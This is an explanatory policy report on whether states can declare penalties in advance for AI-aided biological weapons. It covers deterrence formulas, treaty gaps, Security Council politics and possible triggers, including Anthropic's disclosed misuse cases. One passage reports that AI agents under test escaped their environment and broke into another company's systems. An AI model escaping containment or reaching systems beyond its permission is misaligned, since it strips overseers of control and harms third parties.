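# Whether States Can Declare Consequences for AI Misuse in Advance

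## What does it mean to declare consequences for AI misuse in advance?

A pre-declared consequence is a response to a specified act that governments announce before anyone commits the act. For artificial intelligence (AI), states would agree now on what they will do to a government or group that later misuses the technology. The main case is biological weapons, meaning germs or toxins used against people, animals or crops, because AI systems that help with legitimate biology might also help with such weapons. Domestic criminal law already works this way. The code sets out both the offence and the sentence, and the police and courts exist before the crime does. No equivalent system exists between countries, so states would have to build one or borrow it from treaties they wrote for other purposes.

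A complete arrangement has four parts. The first is a trigger, the act or finding that sets the response in motion. It could be a finished weapon or something much earlier, such as a government's use of an AI model to design one. The second is a body that establishes the facts, including who was responsible (attribution). The third is a set of responses, either a single penalty or a series that grows more severe as violations worsen or continue. The fourth is someone to carry out the responses, usually at some loss to themselves, since a country that cuts off trade with a violator loses the trade too.

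Amanda Moodie Muldowney of the US National Defense University lists the familiar responses to a biological weapons violation: public denunciation, sanctions, military action and action by the UN Security Council. She adds prosecution in national courts or international tribunals, an option suggested by recent chemical weapons cases. She warns that it is hard to say what a proportional response would be, and that the victim may not want to admit what happened. Her essay appears in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection introduced by Paxton and Yassif (2024) for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation.

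*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a trigger that officials agreed on in advance. Raj Panjabi's team had decided that sustained spread between people would be the sign of a real emergency. In 2023, the H5N1 bird flu virus infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi told him to wait, because data from nearby emergency rooms did not point to sustained spread. By his account, the trigger kept officials from dismissing a real emergency and from escalating a false one. But meeting it would have released money for vaccines and treatments, not punished anyone. A declared penalty has to influence a government that is still deciding what to do, whereas announcing a trigger cannot change how a virus behaves.

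That separates the proposal from a ban, which forbids an act but may name no consequence, leaving a would-be violator to guess what would follow. In an address to the UN Security Council in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be...*). That agreement alone would be a ban. A red line is closer to the proposal. It is a limit that a government states in public with a warning that crossing it will bring a response, though leaders often leave the response vague.

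AI companies also set thresholds, but of a different kind. In a typical safety policy, a company commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches some level of dangerous capability. The company judges whether the model has reached that level, and the policy changes only the company's own conduct. A company can also shut out a user, as Anthropic did in five cases of biological misuse that it disclosed in 2026, but it cannot impose sanctions on a country. According to Panjabi, the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed in October 2026, also leaves the companies largely free to decide when a risk has become serious enough to act on.

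### When a threat deters

Announcing a penalty in advance is meant to deter an act by persuading someone that it will do them more harm than good. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a study of military strategy, traces the two standard forms of deterrence to a 1961 work by the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after the act, while deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. Against biological weapons, denial includes fast detection of outbreaks, ready vaccines and checks on who can order synthetic DNA. Declaring consequences in advance is mainly deterrence by punishment.

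Guerra (2026) advocates denial in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calling for a layered system of defence before AI-enabled biological weapons become more advanced. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, another contributor to the collection that Paxton and Yassif introduce, doubts that defence can deter at present. She argues that defences against biological attack are weak, and that a government that boasts of readiness it does not have may draw states and terrorist groups towards these weapons. She objects to denial as a message, which does not weaken the case for better vaccines, but her objection does mean that deterrence would have to rely more on punishment for now.

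How much load it can carry depends on a comparison. In deterrence theory, as Schaub (2009) sets it out in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, the adversary weighs the expected value of complying against the expected value of defying, and discounts each threat by how likely it thinks the threat is to come true. A simple version needs four quantities. Let B be the gain from violating, p the chance that others identify the violator, q the chance that the declared response then follows, and C the cost of that response to the violator. Violating is worth B − p × q × C on average. If holding back is worth zero, the threat deters when

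B < p × q × C

Suppose a government would gain 10 units from misusing AI, the response would set it back 100 units, and the chance of identification is p = 0.5. If the government puts the chance of a response at q = 0.1, its expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. This is less than the gain, so the threat fails even though the full penalty is ten times the gain. At q = 0.3 the expected penalty is 15, and the threat holds. The expected penalty equals the gain at q = 0.2, so the threat deters only when q is higher than that.

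The quantities on the right are multiplied, so a very low value for one of them can make the threat ineffective. In principle, a harsh enough penalty can deter even if it is unlikely to be imposed. With q fixed at 0.1, any C above 200 would be enough. But a response harsh enough to ruin the violator tends to be expensive or dangerous for those who impose it, and the violator knows that, so raising C tends to lower q. Deterrence theorists call q credibility, and deterrence depends on the target's estimate of it.

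Denial lowers B, on the left side of the formula, which makes even mediocre threats more useful. The encyclopaedia article *Deterrence theory* gives a version of the formula that multiplies the benefits of an attack by the attacker's chance of success, and B can stand for that product. In the example, vaccines that halved the chance of success would cut B from 10 to 5, and the weak threat at q = 0.1 would then leave the violator indifferent.

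Schaub points out that restraint also has costs and benefits, so its value is not always zero, and that strategists have studied these less than the costs of acting. A government that believes a rival is secretly arming will see danger in doing nothing, which raises B, the gain from violating compared with abstaining. Praise, aid or an easing of tension in return for restraint would lower B.

The simple condition also leaves out the risk of blaming the innocent. If a government that has done nothing still has a chance f of being falsely blamed, and would then face the same penalty, obeying the rule protects it less, and the condition becomes B < (p − f) × q × C. In the example with q = 0.3, a false-blame rate of 0.2 lowers the right-hand side from 15 to 9, and the threat fails again. False blame is a real concern with biological weapons. Paxton and Yassif cite a study by W. Seth Carus which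 found that 44 countries had been suspected of pursuing such weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme at some point, three only considered one, and the other 18 probably never had one.

The condition has limits that adding more terms won't fix. It uses average outcomes, but people differ in how they feel about risk. A leader who expects to lose power anyway may gamble on a violation that looks bad on average, and a cautious leader may avoid one that looks good on average.

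Misperception does more damage. Schaub recalls two American failures to signal. In 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly placed South Korea outside the American defensive perimeter, and in July 1990 Ambassador April Glaspie failed to convey to Saddam Hussein that the United States would defend Kuwait by force if necessary. The United States went to war both times. These cases are about the best argument for declaring consequences early, because the United States was willing to respond and its adversaries had no clear warning. But trying to deter an adversary can also provoke it. On Schaub's reading, Nikita Khrushchev put Soviet missiles in Cuba to deter an American attack that he wrongly thought was coming, and this provoked the United States.

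Some leaders do not make this calculation. Schaub describes a school of analysis in which governments act abroad mainly to shore up support at home. A foreign penalty may even help such a government by giving it something to rally people against. Other leaders may simply be irrational. Non-state groups are an even harder case. In an essay in the full volume that Paxton (2024) edited, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue that such groups do not usually share the economic, political and military goals of states and may hold apocalyptic aims. They recommend limiting what these groups can do, but for states they recommend influencing intentions through more transparency, better attribution and clearer accountability.

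The condition is useful for sorting proposals by the quantity each would change, even though nobody will ever measure p or q precisely. Better outbreak forensics raises p. A promise to impose sanctions raises C if the sanctions would hurt the target, and raises q only if the target believes the promise.

### What the law already provides

International law has some of the four parts in place. The main treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has 189 parties, nearly every country in the world, but no inspectorate and no list of penalties. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but the treaty does not specify what the Council must do next. In a message to the parties on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the convention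 has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

So the BWC provides a basis for a trigger and very little else. Its parties know this, and a working group has spent four years on ways to strengthen the convention. Compliance and verification are among its seven topics, and it must report to a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) found after the August session that delegations had moved closer on a mechanism for reviewing new science but remained deeply divided over controls on transfers of materials and technology, with only five negotiating days left.

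The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) is the central text on terrorists and other private actors. It forbids states to give any support to non-state actors who try to get or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each state must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts, including helping or financing them, and must control the relevant materials, its borders and its exports. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state, so a scientist in an official weapons programme doesn't count as one. A government that knowingly gave a terrorist group an AI model for weapons work would seem to breach the ban on support. It is less clear whether the export rules cover AI models, because those rules apply to technology that treaties or national control lists already include.

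Resolution 1540 leaves penalties for individuals to national law and names no penalty for a state that fails in its duties. The Council said only that it intended to watch closely and to take "further decisions which may be required".

The Security Council would make those decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Once it determines that a threat to the peace exists, it can order measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations, transport links and diplomatic ties. If it finds those inadequate, it can turn to military action. UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. On paper, the Council therefore has all the responses that a declared consequence needs and the parties to impose them.

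A decision of this kind is difficult to pass because it needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is trying to settle the dispute peacefully. A permanent member accused of building a biological weapon could therefore veto sanctions or the use of force against itself.

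Permanent members use the veto freely. Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), from an independent group that follows the Council, counts seven draft resolutions vetoed in 2024, the most since 1986, and four more vetoes in 2025. These figures exclude what diplomats call the pocket veto, when the threat of a veto leads sponsors to weaken a text or never bring it to a vote. Since 2022, the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, has had to meet within ten working days of a veto. It can recommend measures and has set up investigations after vetoes, but unlike the Council, it cannot bind states.

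A permanent member can treat q as close to zero for any penalty that needs the Council, and a close ally of one can often hope for the same. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told The New York Times in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. Russia and China, which both hold a veto, deny it. A believable consequence for either would have to come from outside the Council, from states acting alone or in a coalition.

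### Why AI has made the question pressing

The gaps in the law are half a century old, but the speed at which AI has moved into biology is new. Scientists recently showed that AI can help produce novel viruses, which prompted Guerra to call for better defences. In September 2026, Bill Gates warned that AI had crossed several thresholds that year, including the capability for a biological attack. Panjabi agrees that a line was crossed, and observes that nothing followed, because nobody had decided in advance what the consequences should be.

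He is careful not to overstate how much has changed. A model can write a research protocol, but a person still has to be able to carry it out, and making a pathogen still takes synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory. Anthropic's five cases are consistent with this. They are evidence that people put troubling questions to AI systems, but they do not establish that any of those people could have built a weapon.

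The more awkward change for deterrence may be that AI makes culprits harder to identify. Another expert quoted by The New York Times feared that AI would let bad actors "hide in plain sight" behind research that looks legitimate. If more governments and groups become able to do dangerous work, and more of that work resembles ordinary science, each threatened penalty will deter less because the guilty party is more likely to go undetected.

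## Who has proposed this, and what have governments agreed to?

No treaty, Security Council resolution or other international agreement appears to specify a penalty for using AI in weapons work. Several people and organisations have proposed parts of a system that would, and governments have started to discuss the dangers. The nearest thing to an agreement between rival powers is a narrow deal between the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents.

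### The proposals

The most prominent request came on 23 September 2026, when Amodei and three other outside speakers briefed the Security Council. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France called the meeting while it held the Council's presidency that month, and it was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, in fields including biology. On that reasoning, AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

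Amodei also defended the choice of forum, telling the Security Council that misuse and loss of control were too serious to leave to economic or technology ministries, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists the three kinds of cooperation he proposed. Countries would begin with narrow agreements that all could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would build systems to assess what the most advanced models can do and to verify each other's commitments. They would also adopt common standards for testing models and notify each other of AI incidents that matter to global security.

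Neither Xinhua nor Borenstein and Peltz mention any penalty in Amodei's proposal. A government that used AI to develop biological weapons would already be in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, so a new agreement would add most if it covered earlier steps than the treaty clearly does, or if it created a way to check compliance. Amodei did ask for checks, but testing a model can only show what it is able to do. Investigators would need other evidence, such as a company's usage records or secret intelligence, to show that a particular government had used the model to design a weapon.

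Much of the meeting was about accidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted faster reporting. The focus on accidents may help explain why penalties didn't come up, because the threat of sanctions might make a government more careful but cannot deter an accident the way it might deter a decision to build a weapon.

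Amodei's 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* comes closer to naming a consequence. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips and chipmaking machines among its members and denies both to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards. He aims to make membership attractive and "the costs of remaining outside it clear". Police and intelligence agencies would also cooperate more closely against terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI.

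Losing access to chips would do a country real harm, and the coalition could impose that loss without the Security Council. But a country would lose access for staying outside the coalition, whether or not it had ever misused AI. A government that expects to go without chips either way loses nothing further by starting a weapons programme. To deter misuse, the coalition would have to hold back some restrictions until a country misused AI, or promise to lift them in return for good behaviour. Amodei also has a commercial interest in chip controls, because they slow down his company's Chinese competitors.

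The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal signed by more than 200 prominent people, urged governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It was published in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. The red lines would limit what AI systems may do and what people may use them for, including help with weapons of mass destruction. The signatories left governments to decide what should happen to violators. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026, and the positions they took that autumn make one before the deadline very unlikely.

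A more developed plan for committed responses deals with a different danger, that foreign governments will steal or sabotage American AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for protecting AI systems, drawn up with the help of more than 20 experts. One of its most important priorities is a US strategy to deter such attacks. The United States would commit itself to specific responses, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic measures, which might follow an attack on AI infrastructure or the theft of a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy.

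The strategy would consist of a detailed, largely classified policy to guide officials across the government and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific. Gekker and colleagues argue for declaring something early because a government that only reacts risks escalation without having had a chance to prevent the attack. They also see reasons to withhold detail. A rigid public commitment might force the United States into a response that doesn't fit the case, and calling certain AI assets strategic might show adversaries what to attack. The second worry matters less for biological weapons, because a threat to punish their development doesn't reveal a target.

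They want independent researchers to work out principles for a graduated response, with different levels of severity for different hostile acts, such as theft of model weights, sabotage, attacks on suppliers and coercion of AI staff. No US government office is currently responsible for extending deterrence policy to these threats.

The two-document design would be harder for a group of countries to use. One government with a long history of imposing sanctions can be vague in public and still worry an adversary. In a coalition, every member would have to see and accept the classified plan, and the more members know it, the more likely it is to leak. If the members did keep the plan secret, an adversary might reasonably wonder whether they had agreed on anything.

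NTI's work deals most directly with penalties for biological weapons. Yassif, Korol and Kane, writing in a collection that Paxton and Yassif introduce, propose using transparency, attribution and accountability to make these weapons economically and politically unattractive to states. In the formula for deterrence, better attribution raises the chance of identification (p), while accountability raises the chance and severity of a response (q and C). Transparency, meaning more openness about biological research, could also raise p and make false blame of innocent governments less likely.

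Elsewhere in the collection, Clarisse Bertherat and her co-authors conclude that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, and Gregory Lewis treats attribution as only a partial deterrent.

Muldowney lists possible responses to biological weapons violations, from public denunciation to prosecution and military action. She builds on Fred Iklé's 1961 argument about nuclear arms control that detecting a violation achieves little unless a response follows. She notes that blaming a country for a violation has harmful consequences for the violator, the victim and the rest of the world. A government that would suffer for making an accusation may prefer to keep quiet, and an adversary can count on that. She expects that building an effective system of accountability will take long and deliberate work, partly within the existing treaty and partly alongside it. Governments would still have to decide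 which response goes with which act.

Other ideas are less closely related to the main case, such as a draft treaty against building superintelligence and threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects. The table below shows how much of a complete arrangement each main proposal includes.

| Proposal | Trigger | Establishing the facts | Responses | Who carries them out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's request to the Security Council | Using AI to develop biological weapons | Model evaluations, verification and incident notices, with no named body | None named | Nobody named |
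| Amodei's coalition of democracies | Staying outside the coalition | No named body | Loss of chips and chip-making machines | Coalition members |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Crossing an agreed limit | Left to governments | Enforcement, with no named penalties | Left to governments |
| Gekker and colleagues | Theft, sabotage or coercion aimed at US AI | US government | Sanctions, diplomatic measures and a classified policy | US government |
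| NTI collection, including Muldowney's essay | Developing or using biological weapons | Better attribution | A range from denunciation to military action | States, courts or the Security Council |

The plan with the most clearly identified enforcer would protect American AI from attack. For AI-aided biological weapons, nobody on this list has yet set out a specific response to a specific act that a government has promised to carry out.

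### Where governments stand

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Governments disagree about what kind of cooperation on AI they want.

Britain has the most ambitious timetable. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that his country would make control of AI central to discussions when it takes over the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. He wants a single set of global standards for safe development, Borenstein and Peltz report. Such standards could eventually define what would trigger a penalty, and the G20's members control enough of the world's trade to make one economically damaging. But the group works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia, any of which could block an agreement.

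The United States rejected the idea at the same meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". This was already American policy. *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, had urged governments in June to see AI as an opportunity and avoid restrictive regulation. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) notes that even the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, takes a different position from President Trump, who called for leaving AI "exactly where it is".

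That makes it unlikely that Washington would support a new international body to investigate misuse, but it leaves open whether Washington would support penalties. The United States regularly imposes sanctions on its own authority. Kratsios was objecting to limits on AI development, and a threat to punish any government that builds a biological weapon would not limit what American companies may develop. An administration that dislikes global governance could consistently make that threat, although there is no sign that this one plans to.

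China wants a larger role for the UN and opposes the sort of coalition Amodei has in mind. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in September that exclusive "small circles" in technology hold back progress and endanger global security, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China initiated in Shanghai. He also called for firm action against terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs that misuse AI. In Xinhua's account, he asked governments to be cautious and responsible with military AI but did not call for action against those that misuse AI.

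Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that Fu made the same point in a Council debate on 24 November, calling on all states to cooperate so that new technologies benefit humanity. China might therefore accept stronger measures against private groups, which Resolution 1540 already covers in part, long before it accepts penalties for states.

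Russia's conditions are harder to meet. Its deputy ambassador told the September meeting that humans must keep control of AI, but that each state should set its own controls. He also said that any international dialogue should take place between governments and rest on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). Under a consensus rule, Russia could block any trigger that might apply to it. If every state sets its own controls, no outside body has the authority to say that a state has broken them.

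UN Security Council members have struggled to agree even on statements without penalties. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and international security with the support of France, Denmark and Greece, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. It recognised both the promise of AI and the risks of irresponsible use, but only four of the Council's fifteen members backed it. In September 2026 the Council was preparing its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. The talks had reportedly been tense, partly because of wording about new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). If members struggle over such wording, they will find it much harder to agree on a list of sanctions.

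The United States and China have made more progress with each other. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. After the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for such incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

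Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained that promise.

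An incident channel could still help deterrence. If a government can explain a laboratory accident or a stolen model before others mistake it for an attack, it is less likely to be punished for something it did not do. States probably cannot use the same channel to impose penalties, because a government that expects to be punished for reporting an incident has a reason to hide it. States that want both reporting and penalties would need separate channels for warnings and accusations.

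### Is an agreement realistic?

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, thinks calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are disconnected from reality. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) gives three conditions for a deal. The parties must share a sense of the threat, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis. They must agree that it needs a response. And there must be few of them, because each new participant makes agreement harder.

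Lewis doubts that the conditions hold. China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss the risks seriously with the United States, and China appears to believe that it can manage them without pausing development. The UN has too many members to be a good place to start. A deal without China would have limited value, but a deal between only the United States and China would leave out Russia, Europe and perhaps India, which will all want a say. Lewis also suspects that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. He recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

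Biology adds a difficulty because the same equipment can serve peaceful and military purposes. Earlier efforts to control biological weapons even considered restricting breweries. Lewis also cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons. He calls the suspected weapons biological, but the United States alleged that they were chemical. The case shows that a government can impose a severe penalty based on bad evidence.

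Lewis is persuasive about a treaty that limits AI, but his conditions matter less for a declaration of consequences, because a threat does not need the consent of the country it is aimed at. A few governments that already agree about the danger could announce what they would do to any state caught developing a biological weapon, with or without AI. A small group also satisfies his third condition. Gekker and colleagues apply this reasoning in asking the United States to declare its responses to attacks on its AI without first negotiating those responses with the likely attackers.

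The first condition might also be met only after the attack that governments needed to prevent. The fear that led Washington and Moscow to negotiate came from a crisis that ended without a nuclear war. A biological crisis might not end so well, and the attack itself could be what finally gives every government the same sense of danger.

Lewis's case has weakened slightly since he wrote on 31 August. Within weeks, the United States and China reached their deal on AI incidents, so China was willing to engage at least that far. But notifying a rival of an accident is a much smaller concession than accepting limits or penalties, so the deal is weak evidence that either country would accept those.

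One of Lewis's own arguments favours declared consequences. He writes that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, that they may well infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal similarly argue in the NTI collection that germs with enhanced pandemic potential spread too uncontrollably to be of any use for attack or deterrence. If this is right, most governments have little to gain from such weapons, and even a moderate penalty could outweigh the gain.

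The history is less reassuring than Lewis suggests. He mentions only two uses of biological weapons, one in a salad bar and one in a subway car, but Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. A government that wants these weapons despite their drawbacks may also be unusually hard to deter.

If a coalition went ahead without China, its sanctions would lose much of their force if China kept trading with the violator, and it would have no right to inspect laboratories in countries that had not agreed to inspections. The coalition would also need the United States, since a threat from Europe alone would be much smaller. Its declaration could worry a country that depends on trade with its members, but would worry China or Russia far less.

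## Which act should trigger a response?

A coalition that announced penalties would have to specify which act triggers them. An AI-aided biological attack would involve several steps: a company builds a capable model, someone asks it for help, a government or group runs a weapons programme, and someone uses the weapon. The coalition could respond at any of these steps. An earlier trigger leaves more time to prevent an attack, but it also applies to more people who were never planning one.

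| Trigger | What others could observe | How early it comes | Risk to innocent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a dangerous capability | Test results | Before anyone misuses the model | High, because limits on the model affect all its users |
| Someone seeks dangerous help from a model | Requests in a company's records | Possibly years before a weapon exists | High, because vaccine and weapons research raise similar questions |
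| A weapons programme uses AI | Laboratories, purchases, documents, informants | Before an attack, but after work has begun | Moderate, because defensive research can look offensive |
| Someone uses a weapon | Illness and traces of the germ or toxin | Too late for the first victims | Low, unless a natural outbreak looks deliberate |

### A dangerous capability

The safety thresholds that AI companies set for themselves are capability triggers. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky calls such policies if-then commitments, under which a developer delays its work if the promised protections are not ready. His main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A company could release such a model only if determined users reliably failed to get that advice. People who disagree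 about when such a model will arrive can still accept the commitment, because those who expect it late, or never, expect to give up little.

Finding out whether a model has the capability is harder. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and basic equipment, and compare their success at making a weapon with that of novices who had no model. Nobody can run it, because success would produce a real weapon. Testers instead use harmless substitutes or, more often, ask the model questions about biology. The model may do badly because the testers prompted it poorly, or well because it memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, in which the protections start when tests suggest that the capability is near.

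Anthropic has acted on similar reasoning. According to its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests showed that its 2025 models were well short of being able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology. The company is no longer certain that this is true of its current models, so it launched recent ones, notably Claude Fable 5, with tighter limits on biological questions.

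Those limits affect many legitimate users. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it knew its filters would send many harmless requests to a weaker model, and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. It still does not recommend its Fable models for professional biology research. A trigger can be this sensitive only if the response is as mild as switching to a weaker model. A biologist who gets a weaker answer loses some time, whereas a country sanctioned by mistake loses far more.

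Capability also makes a poor trigger for penalties because building a powerful model is not in itself wrong. A government could reasonably punish a developer that skipped the tests or left out the protections, but it would be punishing the developer for breaking a safety duty.

### A request for help

Investigators can learn something about a particular person from that person's request to an AI model. Anthropic's threat report, published in September 2026, describes five cases in which scientists used the company's model Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic knows of no earlier public disclosure of this kind by a private firm. In each case, users had evaded the company's ban on access from certain countries or otherwise hidden what they were doing.

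Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application on an online platform that served dozens of life scientists. The application was for research that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military research institute. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept this person on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that most of the help was clerical. A third user had Claude spend about an hour drafting a whole grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the project focused on weakening a virus.

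The other two cases involved toxins. A state-supported researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them. The stated goal was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the system could also produce paralysing agents. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the identities of some agents vague in progress reports.

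Anthropic could not determine whether the work was legitimate. The company wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and withheld the names of the institutions and countries. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon.

Experts also disagreed. Weber, the former Pentagon official, saw "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who was more cautious. He said nobody could determine from the cases whether the research was linked to a weapons programme. Armies study diseases to protect their own troops, and scientists may hide their location because they want the best tools. To judge the research's purpose, he would look at the researcher's publications,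 institution and funding, and at other evidence that the country had a weapons programme.

Even the person making the request may not know its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. People who openly state a violent aim are more likely to be amateurs. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* mentions one such case, reported by Google, of a user who tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. A trigger based on stated intent would catch such people but miss a disciplined state programme.

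A broader trigger would catch too many innocent people. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Suppose one of the 35 belonged to a weapons programme, which Anthropic does not claim, and a screening method flagged 90% of weapons work and 10% of innocent work. On average it would flag 0.9 weapons projects and 3.4 innocent ones, so about four in five of its alarms would be false. That might justify an inquiry, but not sanctions.

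### A weapons programme, or an attack

Article I of the BWC, which bans developing biological weapons, covers any germ or toxin unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease, justifies its type and amount. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion, and the treaty uses it in place of a general list of forbidden germs or experiments. A laboratory may grow a deadly germ to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon. The amount can be a clue to the purpose, because a stock far larger than vaccine research needs is hard to explain.

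Article I applies a different test to equipment, banning weapons and means of delivery "designed" to use such agents for hostile purposes. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, the security scholar Enemark gives the example of a rifle, which is still designed as a weapon even if someone uses it to stir paint. On his reading, a government cannot excuse a biological bomb by saying it built the bomb for defensive tests.

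Enemark applied Article I to three secret American biodefence projects that journalists revealed in 2001. In Project Clear Vision, contractors built and tested a small Soviet-style bomb with harmless contents. Some government lawyers thought this was legal because the aim was defensive, while other officials thought a bomb was illegal whatever its purpose. Enemark considers this project the most likely of the three to have breached Article I. Project Bacchus tested whether terrorists could secretly assemble a production plant from commercial equipment, and he finds its legality questionable at best. Project Jefferson aimed to reproduce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had already described. He thinks the fairer reading is that this was permissible preparation against a known threat, though he has some doubt.

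So even a well-informed outsider could not always tell which side of the line a project was on. Rival governments are unlikely to be as fair as Enemark. In 2005 the US State Department cited Chinese military research on airborne germs among its reasons for suspicion while the United States was planning a biodefence centre to study similar subjects, which Enemark saw as a double standard.

A weapons programme is a better trigger for severe penalties than a request to an AI system. It leaves more traces, such as buildings, budgets and purchases, which investigators can check against the official explanation, though proof may still be difficult. If they find the programme early enough, there may be years left before an attack.

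Responding only after an attack would remove most doubts about purpose. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of biological weapons, and the BWC supplements it, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). But even an attack can be ambiguous. Anthropic points out that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak, because the virus already circulates. A threat limited to use would also let a government build a weapon and keep it ready without penalty.

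### Should it matter that someone used AI?

Using AI does not make a weapons programme any more illegal. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025), a competition paper, explains that the BWC depends on the purpose of the work and not on the technology. If a coalition declared a penalty only for AI-aided weapons, it would have to prove the use of AI as well as the weapons work. It would also seem to treat a programme that relied on older methods as less serious, even though the harm would be the same. Lewis would rather ask what needs to be added to existing agreements such as the BWC.

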